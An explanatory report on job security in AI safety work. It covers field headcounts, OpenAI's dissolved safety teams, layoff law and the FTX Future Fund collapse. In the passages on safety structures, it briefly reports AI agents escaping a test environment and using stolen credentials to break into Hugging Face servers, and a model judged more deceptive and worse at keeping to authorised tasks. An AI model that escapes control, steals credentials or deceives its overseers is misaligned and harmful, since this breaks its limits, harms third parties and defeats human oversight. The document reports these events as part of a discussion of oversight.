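# Job security and institutional change in AI safety employment

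## Who employs AI safety staff, and in what ways can such a job end?

AI safety is the work of finding out how artificial intelligence could do serious harm and making that harm less likely. Some of this work is technical, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or studying how they work inside, and some concerns policy, law and public persuasion. Here, "safety staff" means people who earn a living at either kind of work, and the operations staff who keep their organisations running.

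Nearly all AI safety staff work for one of four kinds of employer. AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have safety teams alongside the much larger groups that build and sell models. Nonprofits, such as the model-testing organisation METR, rely mostly on donations. Universities have research groups, usually built around a professor. Since 2023, governments have also run institutes. Britain has the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026, and is called "the US institute" from here on.

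Since 2022, all four kinds of employer have closed teams, lost funding or taken on new purposes. The field was growing fast at the time, so the problem differs from that of a declining trade, where lost jobs do not come back.

### How many people work in the field

The latest headcount with a stated method is in Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, from September 2025. McAleese estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs, where two half-time workers count as one), with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in everything else. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was 400 FTEs. McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then went through their websites to estimate the staff of each. Where only some of an organisation's people worked on safety, McAleese guessed the fraction.

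The listed organisations have roughly 585 FTEs at nonprofits, 190 at universities, 185 at companies and 135 in government. These figures are approximate because a few organisations fit two categories. Only about 110 of the company staff work for the developers of the largest models, and the rest work for smaller firms that sell security or interpretability tools.

Readers of the analysis criticised some of these numbers as too low and others as too high. One reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research centre, estimated that the centre had about 18 technical safety staff, where McAleese had counted 10. The same reader pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, and that many people do safety work at places that aren't labelled as safety organisations. Another reader, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought that perhaps only a quarter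 of the 25 FTEs listed for that centre belonged in the count. McAleese agreed that the total measures people at recognised safety organisations and is only a proxy for the field.

The company figure looks like the weakest of the four. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) guessed that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary, says this remark was based on a count of about 373 full-time staff, out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese counts 105 at the first three and does not list xAI. Much of the gap may come from different definitions, since nobody has said which roles the larger number includes, and these could range from content moderation to alignment research. If the larger number is right,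 the field's total rises to about 1,360 and the companies' share rises from a sixth to a third, but nonprofits remain the biggest employer either way.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made a rougher, higher guess, telling a newsletter reader that the people working on misalignment alone (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) number "thousands rather than tens of thousands". It seems safest to treat 1,100 as a minimum.

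### Where the money comes from and who can end a team

AI companies get their money from investors and, increasingly, from customers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the documents Anthropic published before selling shares to the public, that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. The salaries of a few dozen researchers are tiny compared with these sums, so a company like this is unlikely to close a safety team simply because it is short of cash.

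Such a company can have elaborate formal governance. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and generally choose a majority of the board, and a special share that gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. But an executive ordinarily decides whether to close a team, without a vote by directors or stockholders.

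The main US law on layoff notice is the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, or WARN. According to the Department of Labor's *Plant Closings and Layoffs*, it requires employers with 100 or more employees to give at least 60 days' written notice of a plant closing or mass layoff that affects 50 or more people at a single site. The Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* adds that a layoff of fewer than 500 people counts as a mass layoff only if it eliminates at least 33% of the jobs at the site, and that losses at different sites are not combined. A company of several thousand that dismisses only a safety team of thirty therefore owes them no notice under the Act, though some states have their own laws. An employer that fails to give required notice may have to pay wages and benefits for the missing 60 days, as Legal Aid at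 Work's *The W.A.R.N. Act* explains, but the Department of Labor has no role in recovering that money.

AI safety nonprofits depend on a small number of donors, the largest of which is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. The director and the board decide whether to close a team, but a funder who declines to renew a grant may leave them no choice, and the funder does not employ the people who then lose their jobs. A funding shock is a sudden loss of money that an employer had received, been promised or planned on. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 caused the best-known one. WARN rarely helps nonprofit staff, because no nonprofit on McAleese's list has more than about 40 safety staff, and few employ 100 people in total. Staff rely instead on the organisation's runway, the number of months it can keep going on its reserves, which serves as notice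 only if someone tells them how long it is.

Universities typically pay the professor, while government or philanthropic grants pay the researchers in the professor's group for as long as each grant runs. McAleese lists most of the academic groups under one person's name, and they commonly have three to fifteen people. A department or central administration can close a centre, but a group probably ends more often because its professor moves or the grants stop. The researcher's warning is then the end date in the contract, known from the start. WARN covers large private universities in principle, but it exempts state employers, which appears to exclude public universities.

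A legislature funds a government institute through votes called appropriations, usually one year at a time. Who can abolish the institute depends on whether it has a statutory basis, meaning a law that creates it. If it has none, a minister or president created it, and the same office can later rename, redirect or close it.

Government employees get the most procedural protection. WARN does not apply to them, but US federal agencies have their own layoff rules, and a new version took effect on September 2, 2026. *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force* (Kupor, 2026), an announcement by the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), describes the new rules. Agencies must give most permanent staff at least 60 days' specific written notice, or at least 30 with OPM's approval. They must rank staff by performance ratings and veteran status, with seniority breaking ties, and release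 the lowest-ranked first. In many cases they must offer a released employee the job of someone who ranks lower.

Two gaps in these rules could matter to a young institute. First, people in their initial probationary or trial period, and those on temporary appointments of a year or less, are not ranked. The agency must notify them in writing, but it can let them go before, or instead of, anyone else. A body that is still hiring will have more such people than an old department. Second, an agency may treat a unit on its organisational chart as a separate pool for layoffs. If it abolishes every position in that pool within 180 days, it does not have to rank anyone or offer anyone a different post. Staff can therefore have weaker claims when their whole unit is closed than when it is only reduced.

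The legislature can also block or reverse government layoffs. According to OPM's *Reduction in Force Actions Affected by Continuing Appropriations Act, 2026*, Congress used a spending law to stop agencies from using any money for layoffs for about eleven weeks, until January 30, 2026, and to cancel certain layoffs that they had carried out between October 1 and November 12, 2025.

### Post, team, purpose and employer

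Losing an AI safety job can mean losing one or more of four things: the post (the paid position), the team (the named unit the post belongs to, with its manager), the purpose (what the work is for, and what the post holder may study or publish) or the employer (the organization that pays the salary). Any of these can end while the others continue.

A team dissolution happens when a team stops existing as a unit, whether or not its members keep their jobs. Reassignment means moving those members to other posts with the same employer. A change of purpose happens when a post survives but its aim or permitted subjects change. The table gives some common combinations.

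| What happens | Post | Team | Purpose | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company dissolves a team and reassigns its members | Kept | Gone | Depends on the new managers | Continues |
| A company dissolves a team and dismisses its members | Gone | Gone | Dropped, or left to others | Continues |
| One researcher's grant runs out | Gone | Continues | Unchanged | Continues |
| A government gives its institute a new remit | Kept | Continues | Changed | Continues |
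| A nonprofit runs out of money and closes | Gone | Gone | Dropped, or left to others | Gone |
| A nonprofit closes and another body hires the whole team | Kept, after a move | Continues | Unchanged | Gone |

Most members of OpenAI's dissolved teams fit one of the first two rows, and the renamed British and American institutes may belong in the fourth.

Real cases can fit more than one row. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, appears twice in McAleese's data, as a research organisation of ten FTEs that closed in 2024 and as an advocacy organisation of five that started the same year. MIRI continued to operate but changed its purpose, and on these estimates it was left with about half as many safety posts. Anyone counting from these entries could mistake the change for a closure or a new organisation.

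The same ambiguity is behind most public arguments about what happened to a team. Suppose a company breaks up a safety team of twenty. Fifteen join product groups, where they go on testing models much as before, three are moved to unrelated work, and two lose their jobs. A former member tells a journalist that the company disbanded the team, which is true. The company replies that it has integrated safety into its products, which fairly describes what happened to the fifteen. The company internally announces a reorganisation, which is also true but is the least informative description, because the word covers both people who keep their work and people who lose their jobs. In the federal rules that Kupor describes, for example, "reorganization" is one of the lawful grounds for separating an employee, but the same procedure can also end in an equivalent post elsewhere in the agency.

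So it helps to ignore the label and ask about each part separately. The test for the post is whether anyone lost pay. A contract that expired because the employer chose not to renew it counts, even though nobody was fired. A resignation does not count, although a cluster of resignations after a dissolution is a reason to look more closely at the answers for the other parts.

A safety team should count as intact if one manager can still hire for its work, defend its budget and turn down requests that would crowd it out. If five product heads each have a few safety researchers, probably none of the heads has safety as their main responsibility.

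The test for purpose is whether the permitted work changed. This is usually the hardest test for an outsider to apply, because a company may change which projects it approves or which papers clear review without announcing it. In the imaginary company, two people lost pay, no single manager is responsible for the work any more, and the permitted work changed for three of the remaining eighteen people. That number will rise if the product groups later assign others to different work.

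## Why do AI companies close or reorganise their safety teams?

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. It dissolved three named safety teams between May 2024 and February 2026, and whether it dissolved a fourth in July 2026 is disputed. Each time, it reassigned the remaining staff rather than dismissing them. These cases are easier to compare because many of the same executives were in charge throughout. But OpenAI has been unusually turbulent, so other developers may behave differently.

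### Superalignment and the promise of computing power

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means the chips, and the time on them, that researchers need to train and run models.

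OpenAI's long-term safety team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company, according to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that the company said it wanted to integrate the work more deeply with its research teams, and that it had begun doing so "weeks ago". If so, the reorganisation started before Leike resigned, and the two resignations can't have been its only cause.

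OpenAI never came close to providing the promised compute, according to the half-dozen people who spoke to Kahn. The company set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between, but leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI did not comment.

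In a later New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on the team or closely with it said it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly replied that the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told The New Yorker that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

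The pledge was ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a percent or two at first and most of it in the final year. The promise also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company meant 5% a year and its total compute then doubled, the team would have been due 2.5% of the new total, and 2% would have fallen only slightly short. If most of the compute was due in the final year, OpenAI could not have broken the promise by May 2024. But closing the team removed any chance of providing the rest later, so even the generous readings don't show that OpenAI kept its promise.

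Many safety researchers left OpenAI altogether that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, told Goldman (2024), for *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work. By late August, he said, only about 16 remained. John Schulman, another co-founder, was among those who left. Kokotajlo described the departures as people "individually giving up", though he could not speak to everyone's reasons and was by then a public critic of the company. He also said some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

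Turnover was already high at OpenAI, at least among people who wrote about policy. The journalist behind the newsletter Obsolete checked four papers from 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of the 29 OpenAI authors were still at the company in October 2024. Some of the 2024 departures might therefore have happened even if OpenAI had kept its Superalignment team.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

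The next team to close was AGI Readiness, in October 2024. Its leader, Miles Brundage, advised OpenAI on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for AGI. He resigned after six years and announced the end of the team in the same message, which Obsolete reproduces. He wanted to work on policy independently and found that OpenAI's limits on what staff could publish had "become too much". He added that some limits were reasonable in a company, and that OpenAI had offered to support his new work.

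OpenAI moved the team's economic researchers together under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. It spread the others among different teams, and Fortune (2024) noted that Brundage did not say which teams. Some projects went to Mission Alignment, a team that Joshua Achiam was then building.

OpenAI also closed its Mission Alignment team. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced the team on September 25, 2024. Its purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that the company disbanded it in early 2026 and transferred its seven employees. OpenAI confirmed to Ropek (2026), for *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, that they had new roles. Any project that had moved there from AGI Readiness therefore lost its team twice in about sixteen months.

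Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and resigned in July 2026, according to Gizmodo. It seems doubtful that Mission Alignment was a successor to Superalignment, although Gizmodo describes it as an apparent one. Superalignment had more than three times as many people and did technical research that needed large amounts of compute, while Mission Alignment's main task was to promote the company's mission.

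### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI formed its Preparedness team in late 2023 to assess whether new models could contribute to catastrophes, for example by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to design safeguards. The team's leadership changed often. In July 2024 the company moved the first head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. The next head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role in spring 2025 to become an "intern" on a team applying AI to health care. Obsolete reports that OpenAI did not publicly announce either change.

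In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams already shared the preparedness work, dividing it into areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. A staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, handled governance. OpenAI nevertheless hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its new head of preparedness in February 2026.

In early July, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose role expanded to vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), it was the second time in under two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

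In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. The company replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

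In both accounts, the work continues and different senior people are responsible for different kinds of risk. Scandinaro, who now works on the implications of AI that improves itself, no longer heads the team. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) suggests that this is the only change. Engadget's original article mentioned "staff cuts", but Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. The remaining dispute is whether several leaders with one boss still make up a team.

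By the previous section's test, a team is intact if one manager can still protect its work. Jain may well be able to do that for safety systems as a whole, but no one now seems to do it for preparedness alone. That is a loss for the team, though it is a smaller change than scattering its staff among product groups whose managers have other priorities. The company had already spread out much of the work by April 2025, so "disbanded" probably makes the July change sound more sudden than it was.

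### Other companies

Microsoft's ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft moved most of them elsewhere in October 2022 and laid off the remaining seven or so in March 2023, during a round of about 10,000 job cuts. It kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. In early 2024, Google split up its Responsible Innovation team, which checked products against the company's AI principles. These teams mostly dealt with the harms of existing products, such as bias, and less with loss of control, which was Superalignment's concern.

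At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the known losses are departures by individual staff. Three people who worked on safety, including the head of product safety, announced around the end of 2025 that they had left.

Some teams have lasted or grown. Members of Google DeepMind's AGI safety group say it grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. Anthropic gained staff because of OpenAI's troubles. Leike joined in May 2024 to work on alignment, and Schulman followed in August, though Obsolete notes that he had moved to Murati's new company by February 2025. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, has changed direction but survived.

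Journalists seldom write about a safety team unless it closes, so a list of news stories will make closures look more common than they are. It will also make OpenAI, which named its safety teams, look worse than a company that never did.

### A leader's departure

Each of these reorganisations at OpenAI came with a change of leader. Superalignment shows how the two can be connected. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023. After Altman returned, Sutskever stopped working at the company and played no part in directing the team, though he did not formally leave until May. Kahn's sources said no one else on the team had enough influence to win the argument for compute. Five said the team's compute problems got worse after the November crisis, while one said they had existed from the start. Leike, the team's last leader, complained publicly about the shortage when he resigned.

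Yet Preparedness lost Mądry and then Candela, and its work continued both times. A likely reason is that OpenAI had published a Preparedness Framework, which commits it to assessing powerful models for particular dangers, so someone had to do the assessments whoever led the team. Superalignment was preparing for models that did not exist yet, and AGI Readiness mainly produced advice. A company can stop either kind of work without delaying its next release. These cases are few, but they suggest that a safety post is more secure when the company needs its results on a schedule.

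It is not always clear whether a leader's departure or the reorganisation came first. Heidecke's departure in July 2026 followed the merger of safety and research, according to WIRED, which saw the internal memo. Leaders may leave because they lost an argument about the reorganisation, in which case the departure is a result of it. Achiam, by contrast, received a new title when the Mission Alignment team closed and stayed for another five months.

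### Competition for compute

Safety researchers who study large models need the same chips as the people who train and sell them, so executives have to choose between safety experiments and product teams when they allocate time on a cluster. They repeatedly chose product teams over Superalignment. The safety team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

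Compute is a weaker explanation for the other closures, because AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment worked largely on policy and the company's mission and probably needed few chips.

The balance can also shift back towards safety. In an August 2026 interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman said that OpenAI had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and to new systems for monitoring its models. The company had paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Superalignment had asked for chips to study a problem that was still years away, but by August 2026 the problem was interfering with OpenAI's own products, which seems to have been a much stronger reason to give safety work a larger share of compute.

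### Pressure to release

Leike's best-known complaint was that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's management also points to speed, but as a reason to reorganise. WIRED reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in the July 2026 memo that "we are training models at a much faster cadence", with much shorter release cycles, and that this was increasing the demands on safety. On this view, a separate team that examines finished models would be too slow.

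In 2022 John Montgomery, a corporate vice president at Microsoft, told the ethics and society team that the company's leaders badly wanted to get the latest OpenAI models to customers fast. Microsoft shrank the team in a reorganisation at the same time.

OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team about two months after Altman sent staff a "code red" memo in December 2025. The memo led to a change of strategy. Dataconomy reported that several projects that did not involve language models wound down as part of a wider reorganisation. A small team with no product would be an obvious candidate for closure when a company narrows its focus, but the timing is the only evidence of a link, and no document made public so far ties the closure to the memo.

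### A share offering and cost cutting

OpenAI called the Preparedness changes part of a "streamlining process" before its initial public offering, according to Engadget. Altman had asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. The company could be worth around $1 trillion when it sells shares, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, and its estimated annual revenue of $40 billion was behind Anthropic's $47 billion. Investors tend to like a short chain of command and clear responsibilities, which gives executives a reason to reorganise.

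Safety was only one of the areas affected. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy all left within about a month, alongside the heads of ethics and safety and the chief futurist. One of Axios' sources saw the departures as an overdue clearing out of weak leaders. The offering is therefore a plausible explanation for the timing in 2026, but it can't explain why OpenAI closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness about two years earlier.

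Cost cutting explains very little at OpenAI. The company grew by nearly 1,000 people, to 1,700, in the year before it dissolved AGI Readiness, according to Obsolete. Moving seven or 25 people to other teams saves nothing on salaries. It might save compute, but Superalignment was getting little compute. Microsoft did cut costs when it dismissed the last members of its ethics and society team, although most of the team had already moved to other jobs.

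In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust in handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Neither explanation involves a reorganisation.

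### Should safety have its own team?

When companies break up a safety team, they usually argue that safety should be part of everyone's work. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all said something like this by 2024, according to Axios. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the 2026 changes as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", in a statement that Calcalist quotes.

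There is a sound practical idea behind this. A researcher who works alongside the people training a model can find a problem while it is still cheap to fix. One who first sees the finished model shortly before its release can do little except object. Testing periods may also be getting shorter. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cut them from months to days, though a spokesperson told Obsolete that this was not a very fair description and that the company's practices remained rigorous. If testers really have only days, they need to have been involved from the start. (Of course, the company also sets the release date, and could choose to give them longer.)

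Integration works less well for research on models that do not exist yet. Kahn reports that after Superalignment closed, Altman and Brockman said they wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and much more emphasis on testing models under development, and less on theories about future ones. They were choosing what to study as well as where researchers sit. A researcher on a product team will find it hard to spend two years on a question that does not arise in any current product.

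Critics of the companies reply that only a dedicated team can make sure safety gets resources and a say in decisions. Superalignment weakens their case, because it had its own budget, a co-founder in charge and a public promise of a fifth of OpenAI's compute, and it still didn't get the compute. But having a separate team made the shortfall visible. Leike could say publicly that his team was short of compute, and journalists could compare what it received with what OpenAI had promised. Outsiders are unlikely to hear about it if 25 researchers in ten different groups each get a little less than they need.

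Constantin makes a better argument for the critics, writing of Preparedness that "no single team now holds the whole picture". Some dangers span several subjects. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in was a cybersecurity problem, but the escape was a failure of control, and the agents did both to get information they needed for a task. Specialists looking only at their own parts could each conclude that the risk was tolerable, so someone has to assess the parts together and have the authority to act on that assessment.

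The incident does not show that a separate team would have prevented it. Preparedness still had its own head when the agents escaped. A former employee told Obsolete that even when OpenAI had several named safety teams, it was hard to find out what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it. In principle, the Safety Advisory Group could keep track of all this. But OpenAI did not name the group's members when it described their role in April 2025, and Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired it then, left the company in July 2026.

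OpenAI's next big release decision gives some support to the company's side. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, reported in late September that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The decision came about two months after the change to Preparedness. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares at the time, so it had strong commercial reasons to go ahead with the release. Staff under the new structure still found the problem, and the company acted on it.

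That is good evidence against the claim that the reorganisation left OpenAI unable or unwilling to stop a release, but weaker evidence that the new structure is better than the old one. The Hugging Face break-in had embarrassed the company only two months earlier, so the executives who shelved Astra may have been more cautious than usual. The tests also measured whether the model behaved as intended, whereas Preparedness mainly tested whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. A model could do well in alignment tests and still be able to give a malicious user dangerous help with biology. The new structure will face a harder test when a model's separate risks in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement each look acceptable to the person in charge of them, and no recent scandal is making the company careful.

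## What happens to nonprofit and university jobs when a funder withdraws?

A nonprofit that loses its main donor often can't afford to keep its staff, whereas an AI company that breaks up a safety team can usually afford to keep paying its members. The biggest loss of this kind so far came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and the FTX Future Fund, one of its charitable arms, collapsed with it.

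### The collapse of the Future Fund

The fund opened in late February 2022 with money from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his companies. By mid-year it had made 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million. Seventy-six of these, worth about $20 million, were for work on artificial intelligence.

The fund gave more than 100 outside "regrantors" budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and typically decided on their recommendations within 72 hours. Nearly half of its grants (119 of 262) were for less than $50,000, and these totaled about $2 million. A grant of that size might pay one person to study or try out a research idea for a few months, so many of the people who relied on the fund probably had no employer to absorb the loss.

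The fund's staff resigned on November 10. They wrote in an open letter that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Fortune, 2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, along with more than 130 related companies.

Bloomberg News put the unpaid promises at about $90 million, citing one unnamed person who knew the fund, while Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund* gives about $160 million. The higher figure looks like a mix-up, because $160 million is also the total the fund said it had awarded by September 1, 2022, according to Fortune (2022), and that total includes grants it had already paid. So $90 million is the better estimate, despite its single source. If that estimate and the award total are both right, grantees had received roughly $70 million by the time of the collapse, or somewhat more if the fund made further awards that autumn.

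Large grants often arrive in instalments, so a funder that withdraws can leave much of what it promised unpaid. The news organisation ProPublica was expecting payments from another Bankman-Fried charity in April 2023 and April 2024 when it learned that both were on hold. Its leaders told staff they would use other resources to keep the work going. Few AI safety nonprofits were large enough to make that promise.

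Several of the field's best-known organisations had taken FTX money, including the Center for AI Safety, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion sites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Another was Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed projects such as 80,000 Hours. All of them had to worry about the money they had already received, as well as any they would no longer get.

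### Why grantees could owe money they had already spent

A clawback is a legal demand in a bankruptcy for the return of money already paid out. The court adds whatever it recovers this way to what the bankrupt company still has and divides the total among the creditors. Most of FTX's creditors were customers who had lost their deposits.

Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, who posts as Molly, described the two main kinds of claim in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022). A preference claim covers payments from the 90 days before the bankruptcy and is meant to stop a failing company from paying favoured creditors first. A fraudulent transfer claim goes back two years, so it could cover everything the Future Fund ever paid. Some state laws go back further.

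A recipient can lose a fraudulent transfer case without having done anything wrong. The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* lets the estate (the bankrupt company's remaining assets and the people who manage them) win by proving that the company made the payment intending to "hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors. The estate can also win by proving that the company got less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return and was in serious financial trouble, such as insolvency. A donation almost always meets the value condition because the donor gets no property back.

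Congress has exempted some charitable gifts, but the exemption was little use to FTX grantees. It covers only gifts from a "natural person", meaning a human being and not a company, and FTX money often came from companies. 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit that works on pandemic preparedness, told Bloomberg News that an FTX company called North Dimension had wired it one of its grants. Even a gift from a person must be no more than 15% of the donor's gross income for the year, unless it fits the donor's usual pattern of giving. The exemption also does not apply if the donor actually intended to defraud creditors.

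Spending the money on salaries does not protect a recipient from having to repay it either. A recipient who acted in good faith can keep a payment only to the extent that they gave the bankrupt company something of value in return. A research nonprofit gives its work to the public, and its employees provide their labour to the nonprofit, not to the donor. An organisation that spent $500,000 of FTX money in good faith on a year of salaries could therefore owe the estate $500,000 and have nothing left to pay it with. Someone who had received a personal grant was in the same legal position and might have had to repay it out of savings.

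Grantees still waiting for money were last in line to be paid. Those with a binding agreement could file a claim as unsecured creditors, alongside the exchange's customers, but in November 2022 nobody knew whether such creditors would get anything.

### How the grantees fared

Losing FTX's funding was easiest for ARC. *Funding from FTX* (2022) announced that ARC would set aside its $1.25 million grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC had not spent most of the grant, and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It called the decision "particularly straightforward" and noted that it would be harder for groups that had already spent their grants. By 2024 ARC had returned the money, less its legal and administrative costs.

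Lightcone was one of those groups. It had received about $4 million in 2022 and, by its own account, had spent almost all of it by the time FTX failed. It offered the estate a settlement worth between $700,000 and $900,000, a large share of its assets. The estate turned this down and sued for about $5 million, including a $1 million property deposit that Lightcone said it had never controlled. Lightcone ran out of money in early 2023 and was in debt until around the third quarter. Open Philanthropy, one of its two biggest funders, declined to contribute to a settlement.

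The legal process was also slow. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that in October 2023, nearly a year after the bankruptcy, FTX's lawyers asked the court for a subpoena to get records from the Center for AI Safety. They had found at least $6.5 million in transfers to the center during 2022. A subpoena of this kind only requires an organisation to provide information, but an organisation that receives one can hardly treat the money as safe to spend on new staff.

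Effective Ventures paid more than the other groups. Its *EV updates* announced settlements of $26,786,503, equal to everything its two charities had received from FTX in 2022. The money came from unspent FTX funds and from donors who had agreed to this use. The charities then decided to make their projects independent organisations over the next year or two, partly because the crisis had shown the drawbacks of keeping them all in one legal structure. Staff at 80,000 Hours kept their jobs and their team but moved to a new employer.

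The estate mostly got its money without going to court. In *FTX examiner report*, Molly quotes the court's independent examiner, who found that FTX had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without litigation. That total probably includes the Effective Ventures settlement, in which case the others paid less than $900,000 each on average. FTX's lawyers worked through a list of over 1,200 donations, starting with the largest, and concluded that the smallest weren't worth the cost of pursuing. Still, Molly knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received demand letters.

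The threat lasted two years. The estate's deadline for filing claims passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, and most grantees who had not been sued by then were safe. (A grantee outside the United States might still face a claim under local law. One in New Zealand expected to wait six years to be certain.)

Nobody seems to have counted the jobs lost. McAleese estimates that the field kept growing, so other funders must have replaced much of the money fairly soon. But even a recovery within a year or two can come too late for a researcher with a few months of savings, who may have left the field by then.

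### The rescue money

Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees within days. It limited the offer to its own areas of interest, which included AI risk. Grantees who had already received their money could also apply if they wanted to set it aside in case they had to repay it. Open Philanthropy warned applicants that it was raising its standards because the same amount of money now had to support more projects, and that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applications.

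Open Philanthropy records $753,162 in grants to help individual grantees with career transitions. That is less than 1% of the $90 million in broken promises, but it was only part of the rescue, since Open Philanthropy lists its grants to organisations separately. A better comparison is probably with the fund's smallest grants, which averaged about $17,000. The $753,162 would have replaced about 45 of those.

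Open Philanthropy chose not to insure grantees against clawbacks. That was hard on organisations like Lightcone, but there was a reasonable argument for it. An estate has little to gain by suing a nonprofit that can't pay, but a rich foundation's promise to cover the bill would make suing much more worthwhile.

### Dependence on Coefficient Giving

The collapse left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. A mid-2026 digest, *AI safety funder bulletin*, lists about $554 million in AI safety grants for 2025, of which Coefficient gave about $400 million, or 72%. The figures are rough, and a few grants may appear twice because some funders give through others.

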